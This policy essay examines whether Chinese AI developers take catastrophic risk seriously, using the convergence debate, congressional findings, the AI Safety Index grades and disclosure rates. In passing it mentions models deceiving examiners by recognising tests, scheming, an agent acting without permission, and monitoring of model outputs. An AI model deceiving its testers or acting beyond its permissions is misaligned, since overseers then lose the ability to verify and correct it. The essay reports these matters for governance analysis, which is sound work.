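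Singer's own assessment had become more cautious by then. In January 2025 he had hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish safety frameworks alongside Western ones. Two more signed, but by October none had published a framework. Another early test, proposed in the June 2025 paper, was whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety and make concrete commitments at the World AI Conference that July. At the conference in Shanghai, the companies' pledges put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks than before, but Premier Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization as part of a programme that increasingly centred on spreading AI around the world. The three analysts concluded that frontier safety remained secondary to development and growth.

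### The China Media Project's objection

Alex Colville of the China Media Project rejected the idea of convergence more directly. In July 2025 Colville named both Singer and Sheehan and called the convergence "imagined". The argument has three premises:

1. The internet regulator's standards give AI safety an official meaning, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list of risks.
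2. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the alliance commitments had given input to those standards.
3. The standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew about them when they made their pledge that December.

Colville concluded that when these companies promise to make AI safe, they probably mean a party-led effort that puts political security first.

The standards partly support this. They describe a form of red-teaming in which the developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it monthly. A set of sample questions, partly written by a key body in the drafting process, tests whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Another question presents Taiwan's democratisation as an attempt to undermine national unity. A developer that worked through such a list could honestly report that it had red-teamed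 its model.

Colville then asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's named some programmes but also promoted official ones. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, a third-party service, so a filter on DeepSeek's own website can't explain the model's answer. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through any democratisation process.

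This small test shows that the models follow the party's line on some subjects. The law requires them to, so the result is weak evidence of whether their developers also care about people using AI to make pathogens or about losing control of AI systems.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what the pledge means from companies' help in drafting the standards. A company has reason to help write a standard it must meet to stay in business, and doing so doesn't show how it understood a separate pledge. It can employ some people to test for banned political content and others to test for biological weapons risks. Colville acknowledged that companies have their own internal benchmarks, which vary. Sheehan's reading of the Third Plenum also suggests that the party can treat AI as a public hazard separately from what chatbots say.

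But part of Colville's argument is enough to undermine Singer's. If a company can satisfy a promise to red-team by asking its model about Taiwan, then a similar promise from OpenAI or Google doesn't show that the companies share a purpose. To show that, the promises would have to name the same risks, and the alliance text lets each company choose which risks to test for.

Colville raised another objection, which applies even if the developers are sincere. Benjamin Hilton, who writes about AI safety strategy, says one of AI's catastrophic risks is that it could strengthen authoritarian governments by helping them control information. By that definition, a Chinese developer adds to a catastrophic risk when it obeys the content rules. A company could therefore do well on assessments that cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control while making censorship more effective.

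### Companies that answer to Beijing

In *Red Lines*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Daniel Remler argued that the party's power over companies matters more than the companies' intentions. Laws that took effect in 2017 oblige Chinese organisations to help the intelligence and security services. Remler wrote that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the party, and that the party treats AI as a tool of political control and great-power competition. He therefore described China's AI rules as an instrument of political control, and called some Western advocates of cooperation with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant".

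His account of the law is good evidence of what a company would do if the party gave it an order, but weaker evidence of what it does without one. The state has so far demanded little on biological weapons or loss of control, so developers have had to make many of their own choices about these risks.

Remler's evidence about those choices damages the companies more than his legal argument does. He wrote that no Chinese model's technical paper mentioned testing for biological risks. He also cited a benchmark of how often models refuse harmful biological questions. Refusals fell sharply between successive releases, and he linked the drop to the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

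| Developer and model family | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Hunyuan | 98% | 6% |
| ByteDance, Doubao | 96% | 7% |
| MiniMax | 34% | Less than 1% |

Rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the collapse. Remler inferred that the developers were adding safety measures afterwards to match published scores.

The fall from 98% to 6% is stronger evidence than the recovery. If Tencent had put a few dozen such questions to its new model before release, it would have seen the problem. Either it did not ask them or it released the model despite the answers, and both are hard to reconcile with its alliance pledge to test models rigorously. The recovery is harder to interpret, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have fixed the fault once outsiders noticed it, and so would a careful company that had not known about it. A better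 test would be whether the next generation of models kept its refusals without further public criticism.

Remler sometimes claimed more than he had shown. After reporting that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refused most harmful biological questions, he concluded that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks. He also left uncontrolled autonomous behaviour largely to other researchers, so *Red Lines* says little about whether the companies worry about losing control of their models.

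In Congress, two Republican committee chairmen made a similar case in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a report on the House Select Committee on China's joint investigation with the House Homeland Security Committee. They wrote in the foreword that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Their staff spent seven months investigating, mostly looking at American customers. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also held closed meetings with officials, industry and academics, and received classified briefings. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the three companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

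This is good evidence about why American firms choose Chinese models, which are cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable as the best. None of the committees' five main findings is about what Chinese developers want their safety work to achieve.

The chairmen's evidence on funding does help to explain the companies' behaviour. They reported that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing were sustaining leading developers through heavy losses, and that the State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A developer that kept its model weights private for safety reasons might therefore be going against the policy of a government that was helping it stay in business.

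The chairmen also cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models. Such deception is a reason to be wary of the developers' promises in general, though a company could copy its rivals and still take the risk of biological weapons seriously.

An American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It put the model about level with Mythos Preview, which the chairmen said had been judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. They estimated that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

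As a Seoul signatory, Zhipu had promised to say what level of dangerous capability would make it act. Its decision to publish the weights could mean that it had no such level for cyberattacks, that it had set the level higher than the model reached, or that it thought its precautions were sufficient. Outsiders could not tell which because Zhipu had not published a framework.

Remler and Singer drew opposite conclusions from the state's influence over Chinese companies. Singer thought the industry ministry's backing gave the alliance commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Remler thought the state's power over companies made their commitments nearly worthless. Both expected the companies to follow the party's lead, so their disagreement is about what the party wants.

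### Control against speed

Lee took up that question in September 2026, just after Xi Jinping visited Washington. Lee wrote that Americans mostly argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast AI should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure it. In China the main argument is about control and speed, because the party worries that AI will weaken its command of information, data and social order but also wants the whole economy to adopt AI quickly.

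Lee matched these aims, with some overlap, to parts of the Chinese state. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator lean towards control, while the planning agency and the industry ministry lean towards speed. The latter two are central to a national plan to raise the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build data centres and show off new uses of AI. A smaller community that includes Shanghai AI Lab works on frontier risks, but it appears to have much less authority than either camp.

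Lee judged that the companies' safety work "is real" but that the political content rules are the more immediate worry. Lee concluded that a company will struggle to prioritize preventing distant catastrophes when its political and commercial survival is already at stake.

The claim that the work is real has the weakest support. Lee cited Zhipu's signing of the Seoul commitments, the alliance pledge, and the press report about DeepSeek's unpublished tests. The first two are promises, and the press report relies on an unnamed source.

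The ranking of the companies' worries is more convincing, though Lee inferred it from their incentives and did not survey their staff. The filing rules require companies to test for political content but not for help with a pathogen. Some foreign visitors to the companies formed a similar impression.

The ranking could also change. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column published on 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) argued that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

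### The party's own reasons to fear loss of control

Lee's contrast between control and safety is weaker when the danger is losing control of an AI system. Remler described a party that tolerates no independent centre of power. An AI system that nobody could correct or shut down would be such a centre, so a party like this should want to prevent it more than most governments do.

The party also has a practical reason, because its content rules depend on models behaving in use as they did in testing. A model that could recognise a test and deceive its examiners might answer all 2,000 questions correctly and then give the public different answers. The censors therefore need some of the same tools as researchers who study deceptive AI, including ways to find out what a model will do when nobody is checking.

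However, a government confident in its own power may not see the danger as urgent, and many people in China find the Western warnings remote. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo described how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. Such confidence can guide policy even if it is mistaken, as it seems to be for open-weight models, because copies run on computers around the world and a Chinese blackout would not stop them.

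Even if the party worries about AI, it might choose remedies that do little to restrain developers. The security minister Chen Yixin responded to the risks he described by calling for stronger party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. According to Lee, Chen did not propose slowing AI development, and public military doctrine offers little sign of support for restraint either. Sheehan quoted a long-standing party phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

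China's diplomacy in September 2026 was also mixed. The foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering" a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to coordinate on slowing frontier development. Within weeks, according to the White House, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.

The party may also define success differently from foreign assessors. A powerful model that always obeyed the party would solve the party's control problem, but Colville would consider that model dangerous. Research that makes models more obedient could help both to prevent runaway AI and to tighten political control.

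It is difficult to tell from public statements how worried anyone is. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributed the quiet of China's AI debate to "control, not consent". If so, a lack of public alarm among engineers is not evidence that they feel safe. Likewise, an executive who repeats an official warning may be showing loyalty more than concern.

If the party came to fear loss of control, the regulator could add tests for it to the filing process. That might make the models safer, but outsiders would learn less about the companies' own aims from the tests, because companies would have to run them to do business. For now, most work on catastrophic risk is voluntary, so outsiders can learn about each company's aims from what it chooses to do and publish.

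## The AI Safety Index and its grades for Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. The index grades developers on what they do and publish about safety, and Chinese companies have done badly in it. The Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each and DeepSeek an F. However, an American and a European company also failed, and the leader, Anthropic, got only a C+.

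The grades are a better guide to each company's disclosure gap than to how much it cares about safety. The disclosure gap is the difference between what a developer promises or does about safety and what it publishes on the subject.

### How the institute grades companies

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), which is about tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders checked them
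- current harms (9), which covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety (4), which covers plans, monitoring and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), which is mostly about whistleblowing
- information sharing (10), which covers what a company tells the public and governments, and its positions on regulation

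The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. They relied mainly on system cards (documents published with a model that report its tests, risks and safeguards), research papers, company policies, interviews and news reports. In April they also sent companies a survey of about 35 questions on matters they rarely make public, such as testing by outsiders. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

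Seven reviewers then graded the companies from sheets of evidence the staff had prepared. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains that suited their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators within each one. A written scale defined the grades. In existential safety, for example, a D meant a vague or incomplete plan and an F meant no credible strategy.

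The institute converts the reviewers' grades to points and averages them to get a score for each domain. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Existential safety has fewer indicators than information sharing, so an indicator in existential safety has, on average, two and a half times the influence of one in information sharing.

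The institute chose companies partly by how their models ranked in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company had sustained its investment in research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The index omits Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun, so it can't be used to judge most of China's leading developers.

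### The Summer 2026 grades

| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
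| Overall score | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where much of the evidence comes from benchmarks that other organisations run. Their C- was one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind's C, and well above Meta's D-. Reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected and praised its openness about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also credited it with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. This domain also covers American allegations that all three Chinese companies support China's military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny.

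All three companies failed risk assessment, which is graded on what a company has documented about its current flagship model. The staff found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks in the documents for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. Z.ai said it had released the same version of GLM-5 that it had tested for safety, but gave no details of the tests for biological and chemical risks. It did publish a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. A company could use such a score to identify a risk or to promote its model, and the staff did not treat Z.ai's score as risk assessment.

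Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks. Reviewers gave them some credit for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic", and raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades slightly for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek received an F even though the grading sheet lists all three companies as signatories of the July 2025 version of the alliance commitments. AI Frontiers had noted that DeepSeek was absent from that round.

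### Why DeepSeek's letters do not match its score

DeepSeek received four Fs and two D-s across the six domains. An F is worth 0 points and a D- is worth 0.7, so the grades total 1.4 points and average about 0.23. The institute published a score of 0.47, about twice that average.

The difference arises because the institute averages the reviewers' points before assigning letters, so the overall score keeps the fractions that the letters drop. The institute also seems to round down when it assigns a letter. It gave xAI an F for 0.65, just short of a D-, and in the previous edition it gave Alibaba a D- for 0.98, just short of a D.

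The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, but an invented example shows how the numbers can fit together. Suppose that five reviewers grade each of DeepSeek's four F domains, and in each of them three reviewers give an F and two give a D-. The average is 0.28, which rounds down to an F. In the other two domains, half of the reviewers give a D- and half give a D, for an average of 0.85, which rounds down to a D-. The overall score is then:

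(4 × 0.28 + 2 × 0.85) ÷ 6 = 2.82 ÷ 6 = 0.47

The real grades may have been different, but they cannot all have been Fs in the four domains where DeepSeek failed. If the institute rounds down, the two D- domains scored less than 1.0 each, so together they contributed less than 2.0 of the 2.82 points. The rest must have come from the domains marked F, so at least some reviewers gave DeepSeek some credit in those domains.

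The same arithmetic is a reason to ignore the order of Z.ai and Alibaba. Their letter grades alone would put Alibaba ahead, 0.68 to 0.57, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01. In a domain with five reviewers, one reviewer could make that much difference by changing a single grade from a D to a D-.

### The grades from 2025 to 2026

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the six graded in the index's first edition, in late 2024. It got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that a forum user reposted as *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In Summer 2025, Z.ai failed with a score of 0.62 and DeepSeek with 0.37. Alibaba was not yet in the index.

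The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025) gave passing grades to all three Chinese companies, with scores of 1.12 for Z.ai, 1.02 for DeepSeek and 0.98 for Alibaba. The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades. This was true of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but Z.ai scored slightly higher than Meta.

Six months later, all three scores had fallen. The letter grades for each domain in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), show where the companies did worse.

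| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ to F | D to F | D to F |
| Current harms | D to C- | D+ to C- | D+ to D- |
| Safety frameworks | D-, unchanged | F to D- | F, unchanged |
| Existential safety | F, unchanged | F, unchanged | F, unchanged |
| Governance and accountability | D to F | D+ to D- | D to F |
| Information sharing | C- to D | D+ to D | C- to D- |
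| Overall score | 1.12 to 0.88 | 0.98 to 0.87 | 1.02 to 0.47 |

Changes to the method do not seem to explain the fall. The institute changed only a few details of the index and added two indicators, both on current harms, an area where Z.ai and Alibaba improved. The panel gained one reviewer but was otherwise largely unchanged. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind barely moved, so the panel did not become stricter with everyone.

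A more likely cause is that the companies documented less about their newer models, at least in risk assessment. But reviewers may also have lost patience with companies that still had nothing to show, and there is no way to check because their grades are confidential. It is also unclear which DeepSeek model they were judging, since the sheet on risk assessment names V4 and the one on information sharing names V3.2.

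DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in six months, then fell by more than half in the next six. Its safety work could have changed that quickly, but its documentation or the reviewers' judgement could have changed more easily. The fall is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek became less worried about catastrophic risks in early 2026.

The Summer 2026 edition is the latest on the Future of Life Institute's website. The institute released the previous winter's edition on 2 December (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), so a new one may appear soon.

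### What reviewers saw on existential safety

Existential safety is the domain closest to the companies' promises to keep AI under human control. Six of the nine companies failed it, including all three from China. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D, but reviewers thought even these three had no explicit safety strategy.

The staff found no public strategy from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai said in the survey that it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) controllable, safe and beneficial. It said it had not published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and many solutions were still uncertain. That might justify calling the plan provisional, but it is a weaker reason to keep all of it private.

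Z.ai's answers about the use of models inside the company were more informative. It said that it has formal risk management for internal use, though with less stringent requirements than for public releases. This covers cyberattacks, AI that does AI research, models that understand their own situation, and scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing other goals. The company said it takes these precautions:

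- It logs everything that goes into and comes out of its models during internal use, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days.
- It analyses the logs for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world.
- It monitors outputs live, and automatically edits or replaces suspicious ones.

Z.ai's answers are some of the best evidence in the index that a Chinese developer's concern goes beyond compliance. A company worried about losing control of its own models would do the things Z.ai reported, and no binding Chinese rule explicitly addresses such risks. But Z.ai selected its answers from a list and gave no examples or results, and the institute could not verify the answers.

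Other survey answers from Z.ai were less reassuring. The company had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release. It described one safety team, with at least ten technical staff, which works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. It listed no forward-looking safety research, though the survey asked about it.

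Z.ai said it had all the emergency measures the institute asked about, including a documented response plan, a 24-hour duty roster, at least one full drill in the past year and a tested ability to roll back to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. A rollback would not affect downloaded copies of its open-weight models.

Z.ai also said it has a written policy of telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it has no such policy. Z.ai's policy would be more reassuring if outsiders knew the limit, which a published safety framework would include.

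The Chinese companies did particularly poorly on the institute's count of research papers. The count covered technical work that could plausibly help prevent extreme risks, such as methods for overseeing powerful models or testing them for dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Safety research publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 |
| OpenAI | 28 |
| Meta | 9 |
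| Alibaba Cloud | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral | 0 each |

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026 alone. The two counts define safety research differently, and the institute may have missed papers that company engineers wrote with university groups. Even so, the contrast supports the impression from Concordia AI's reports that Chinese safety research is growing mostly outside the companies that build the leading models.

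None of the three Chinese companies ran a mentorship or grant programme for outside safety researchers, but they got credit for open-weight releases, which let researchers study a model in depth. DeepSeek also publishes intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), which the staff thought were useful for research. The companies may have released their weights for commercial reasons, but researchers benefit just as much.

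The information-sharing sheets give some evidence on whether concern is growing. In October 2025 Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No corporate leader at the other eight companies signed. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

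No regulator asked for Zhang's signature, so it is hard to explain as compliance. It is also hard to reconcile with Z.ai's later ambition for a "fully self-training" model.

DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli warned at a state-backed conference in late 2025 that AI could have dangerous effects on society and jobs. The staff saw this as a sign that DeepSeek was engaging slightly more with existential risk, but a warning about unemployment is weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI. Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss existential risk in public.

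### "Complete passivity"

The institute criticized all three Chinese companies in the same words, writing that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". In its view, a developer of very powerful AI that simply defers to the state shows "complete passivity" about existential safety.

The evidence on incident reporting illustrates the first criticism. For Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the staff filled the sheet with the same summary of two Chinese regulations, which require providers to remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. The summary does not describe what any of the three companies did. Any company that runs a chatbot in China would get the same entry, so the credit given for it is evidence of a legal duty rather than of the company's own aims.

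But the criticism doesn't apply equally to the three companies. The institute praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai for building some safety research into its products and for its internal precautions. It did not report any progress by DeepSeek.

The charge of passivity depends on how little the Chinese government has told companies to do about extreme risks. As of June 2026, the institute had found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covered the risks of frontier AI. A 2022 Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but it is a local rule and the three companies develop their models elsewhere. A draft Shanghai standard lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its article on testing covers only help with cyberattacks.

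The government had offered even less on existential safety. The institute could cite only speeches by Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping and an earlier version of TC260's framework. That version was voluntary, and so is the later one. A company that did only what the government required would therefore have no real plan for keeping control of a very powerful system.

This is a sound argument against relying entirely on the government, but the institute did not show that the companies do so. It inferred that DeepSeek and Alibaba are passive mainly because neither has a public strategy. They might have private plans or might not have thought about the problem at all. Z.ai says it has a plan, and if its account of its internal monitoring is true, it is not completely passive.

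A Chinese company could also reply that a government should decide how much risk society accepts. The reviewers partly agree, since they concluded that frontier safety could no longer depend on self-governance and needed outside verification. But a company that wants the state to set the limits can still study how to keep its models under control in the meantime. The three companies have published little safety research, which suggests that they are doing little of this work or are unwilling to share more of it.

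### Does the index reward Western habits?

American developers often make voluntary commitments and publish long documents about them, while Chinese developers more often follow government rules, technical standards and even draft rules. A critic could say that American companies get better grades because the index's criteria favor the American way of managing safety. The institute conceded that a fair comparison is difficult, and that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own commitments or a government's draft rules.

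Some indicators support the critic. One is whether a company has reported to a G7 scheme, although China is not in the G7, and another is whether it has signed the EU's code of practice for AI. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. For one of them, the staff rated company policies on 29 items, drawn largely from an international standard, business guidelines and an EU directive, and scored an item zero if they found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Alibaba 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers on AI safety.

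Politics may also limit what Chinese executives can say. Another indicator credits companies whose leaders speak openly about extreme risks. The staff's notes on DeepSeek cite a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. If that is right, its chief executive's silence is not a good measure of his views.

To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave reviewers an account of Chinese rules, from national laws with fines of up to 5% of turnover to voluntary standards. Its staff also recorded that DeepSeek and Alibaba had helped draft national standards, which is a more typical way for a Chinese company to influence policy than testifying or lobbying in public. This information should have stopped reviewers from assuming that a company without voluntary pledges faces no constraints. Each reviewer still decided how much credit to give a company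 for obeying the law.

The panel also includes Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He can correct misunderstandings about China, but he is one of seven reviewers, and the Future of Life Institute does not publish which domains he graded or what grades he gave.

The Winter 2025 edition found that Chinese law sets a stronger baseline than Western law on some indicators, such as requiring companies to label AI-generated content and report certain incidents to the authorities. This is evidence that the index can credit the Chinese approach. However, these rules mainly concern illegal or misleading content, so they reveal little about how a company would handle a model that could help make a weapon or escape control.

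The index gave failing grades to companies in the United States, China and Europe, which also weakens the idea that it is biased against companies for being Chinese. Mistral, a Western company that releases open-weight models and has published no safety framework, scored 0.33, lower than any of the Chinese companies. Companies that publish little seem to do badly wherever they are based, which does not rebut the criticism that the index rewards publication.

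By a rough estimate, the two most disputed domains, governance and information sharing, account for only a small part of the gap between Anthropic's and Z.ai's grades. Based on the letter grades alone, Anthropic averages 2.55 across all six domains and Z.ai averages 0.57. Without those two domains, the averages are 2.25 and 0.60, and the gap narrows from about 2.0 points to about 1.7.

The four remaining domains also depend partly on publication, but that is harder to call a purely Western demand, because it partly matches promises these companies chose to make. Z.ai promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, and told the institute two years later that it still hadn't. The Chinese alliance commitments also include a pledge of transparency.

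Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company changes its commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Reviewers could compare the old wording with the new. If DeepSeek had relaxed an internal limit in the same months, nobody outside would have known. An index that rewards publication may overrate companies that write good documents, but publishing also exposes them to criticism that more secretive companies escape.

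### Poor transparency or poor practice

The institute admits it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. Companies control most of the evidence, and the institute says it has to assume their official reports are truthful. The grades can therefore be too low for a company that does good work in private, and too high for one that exaggerates.

DeepSeek may be an example of the first problem. If it tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, as the press has reported, its F for risk assessment is a fair grade for disclosure but an unfair one for testing. Z.ai may be an example of the second, because it got credit for survey answers that nobody outside the company has checked.

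An F could describe a developer that tests well but publishes nothing, or one that doesn't test, and the difference matters when outsiders decide what to ask of a company. The first could improve quickly by releasing summaries, perhaps without the details that would help attackers. The second would have to hire people, build tests and be willing to delay a release.

The governance grades have a similar problem. DeepSeek and Z.ai both got an F, although neither had a public record of retaliating against whistleblowers. Alibaba got a D-, even though in 2021 it dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Alibaba has published a code of ethics that gives some protection to people who report misconduct, so reviewers at least had a policy to assess. Some reviewers gave DeepSeek and Z.ai credit for having no known incidents, though this is weak evidence in a country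 where the state restricts the press. Others thought there was simply not much to evaluate.

Other ratings don't offer a clear second opinion on the Chinese companies. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, so it would have had little to assess at three companies that had published none by June 2026. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, tracks developers' safety practices and research, but the institute itself had to add Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to his list of research. Even if these ratings agreed with the index, they would not be fully independent of it, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain and based its research count on Stein-Perlman's list.

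## How often Chinese developers publish safety results

The AI Safety Index grades only three Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis covered nine and used a simpler test, searching for a published safety result for each model the companies had released. It found one for 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6%.

That number is good evidence that outsiders learn almost nothing about the safety of a typical Chinese release. It is weaker evidence about the most capable models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, and it doesn't measure how much testing the companies do.

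### What SemiAnalysis counted

China Economic Review, relaying a Reuters report, gave figures for 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Researchers could match a safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and nine of those had such a result at or before launch. Another 813 had no safety disclosure. The other rows of this table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| What researchers found | Releases | Share |
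|---|---|---|
| A matched result, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matched result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 13 releases in the third row presumably included some safety information but no result for the specific model. A developer might have described its testing process without giving scores, or given scores for a whole family of models. Counting these releases as disclosures would raise the total only to 44, or 5.1%.

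Only the nine releases in the first row (1.1%) had a safety result by the time they launched. Thorbecke wrote that 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by" a published safety report, but that figure includes releases whose results came out after launch. It also counts releases with any safety result, which could be a single score on one benchmark rather than a full report.

The 31 results may also include some on offensive language or political content, if SemiAnalysis accepted any safety evaluation. In that case, even fewer releases would have published results on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some cases are hard to classify, such as Z.ai's CyberGym score for GLM-5.

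### How the choice of models affects the rate

The nine companies made 857 releases, an average of about 95 each. No company has built 95 flagship models in under six years, so most of the releases must be smaller models, such as compact versions for phones, models for one narrow task or compressed copies of larger models. Each counts as much as a flagship, so a company that published thorough test results for its best model and then released nine small variants without results would score 10%.

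That would be harsh, because a compressed copy usually can't do anything dangerous that the original couldn't. But if a developer further trains a model to write code, the new version may be better at cyberattacks, and the original's results would no longer describe it.

The headline figure is compatible with very different disclosure rates for flagships, so the choice of denominator could matter a lot. As an invented example, suppose each of the nine companies released two flagships a year for three years, or 54 in all. If all 31 published results were for different flagships, the flagship rate would be 31 out of 54, or 57%. If none were for a flagship, it would be zero.

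This choice has much less effect on the rate for results published by launch. Even if all nine of those results were for flagships, they would cover only 17% of the 54 flagships. The rate would reach half only if the nine companies had released just 18 flagships in total since 2021, or two each. So it is fairly safe to conclude that even the best Chinese models usually launched without a published safety result.

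The starting date also makes the companies look worse. Models from 2021 and 2022 could give little help in making weapons, and no Chinese developer had yet promised to test for such dangers. A fairer test of whether companies kept their promises would start with the alliance commitments of December 2024. Even if only a third of the releases came after that date, which is probably an underestimate, and all 31 results did too, the rate would be only about 11%, and about 3% for results published by launch.

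Pooling almost six years of releases can also hide a recent improvement. If companies had published nearly all of the 31 results in 2026, an analyst could reasonably say that their habits were changing, but the pooled rate would be the same as if they had published a few every year.

The AI Safety Index's information-sharing grades are better evidence than the 3.6% figure of whether Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. The grades put the Chinese companies well below Anthropic but close to xAI. The 3.6% figure is not enough for a fair comparison, which would also have to count the small and specialised models that American companies release, often without a long safety document.

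The alliance commitments are a more useful standard than American practice. The version restated in July 2025 requires a company to tell the public about a model's limitations and potential risks, though not to publish test results. A signatory that has since released a model with no safety disclosure has probably broken that promise, unless it covered the model in a more general document that the researchers did not find or count.

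### No test, a private test or a late result

When a result is missing at launch, the developer may not have run the test, may have kept the result private, or may have published it later. Of these failures, SemiAnalysis could identify only late publication.

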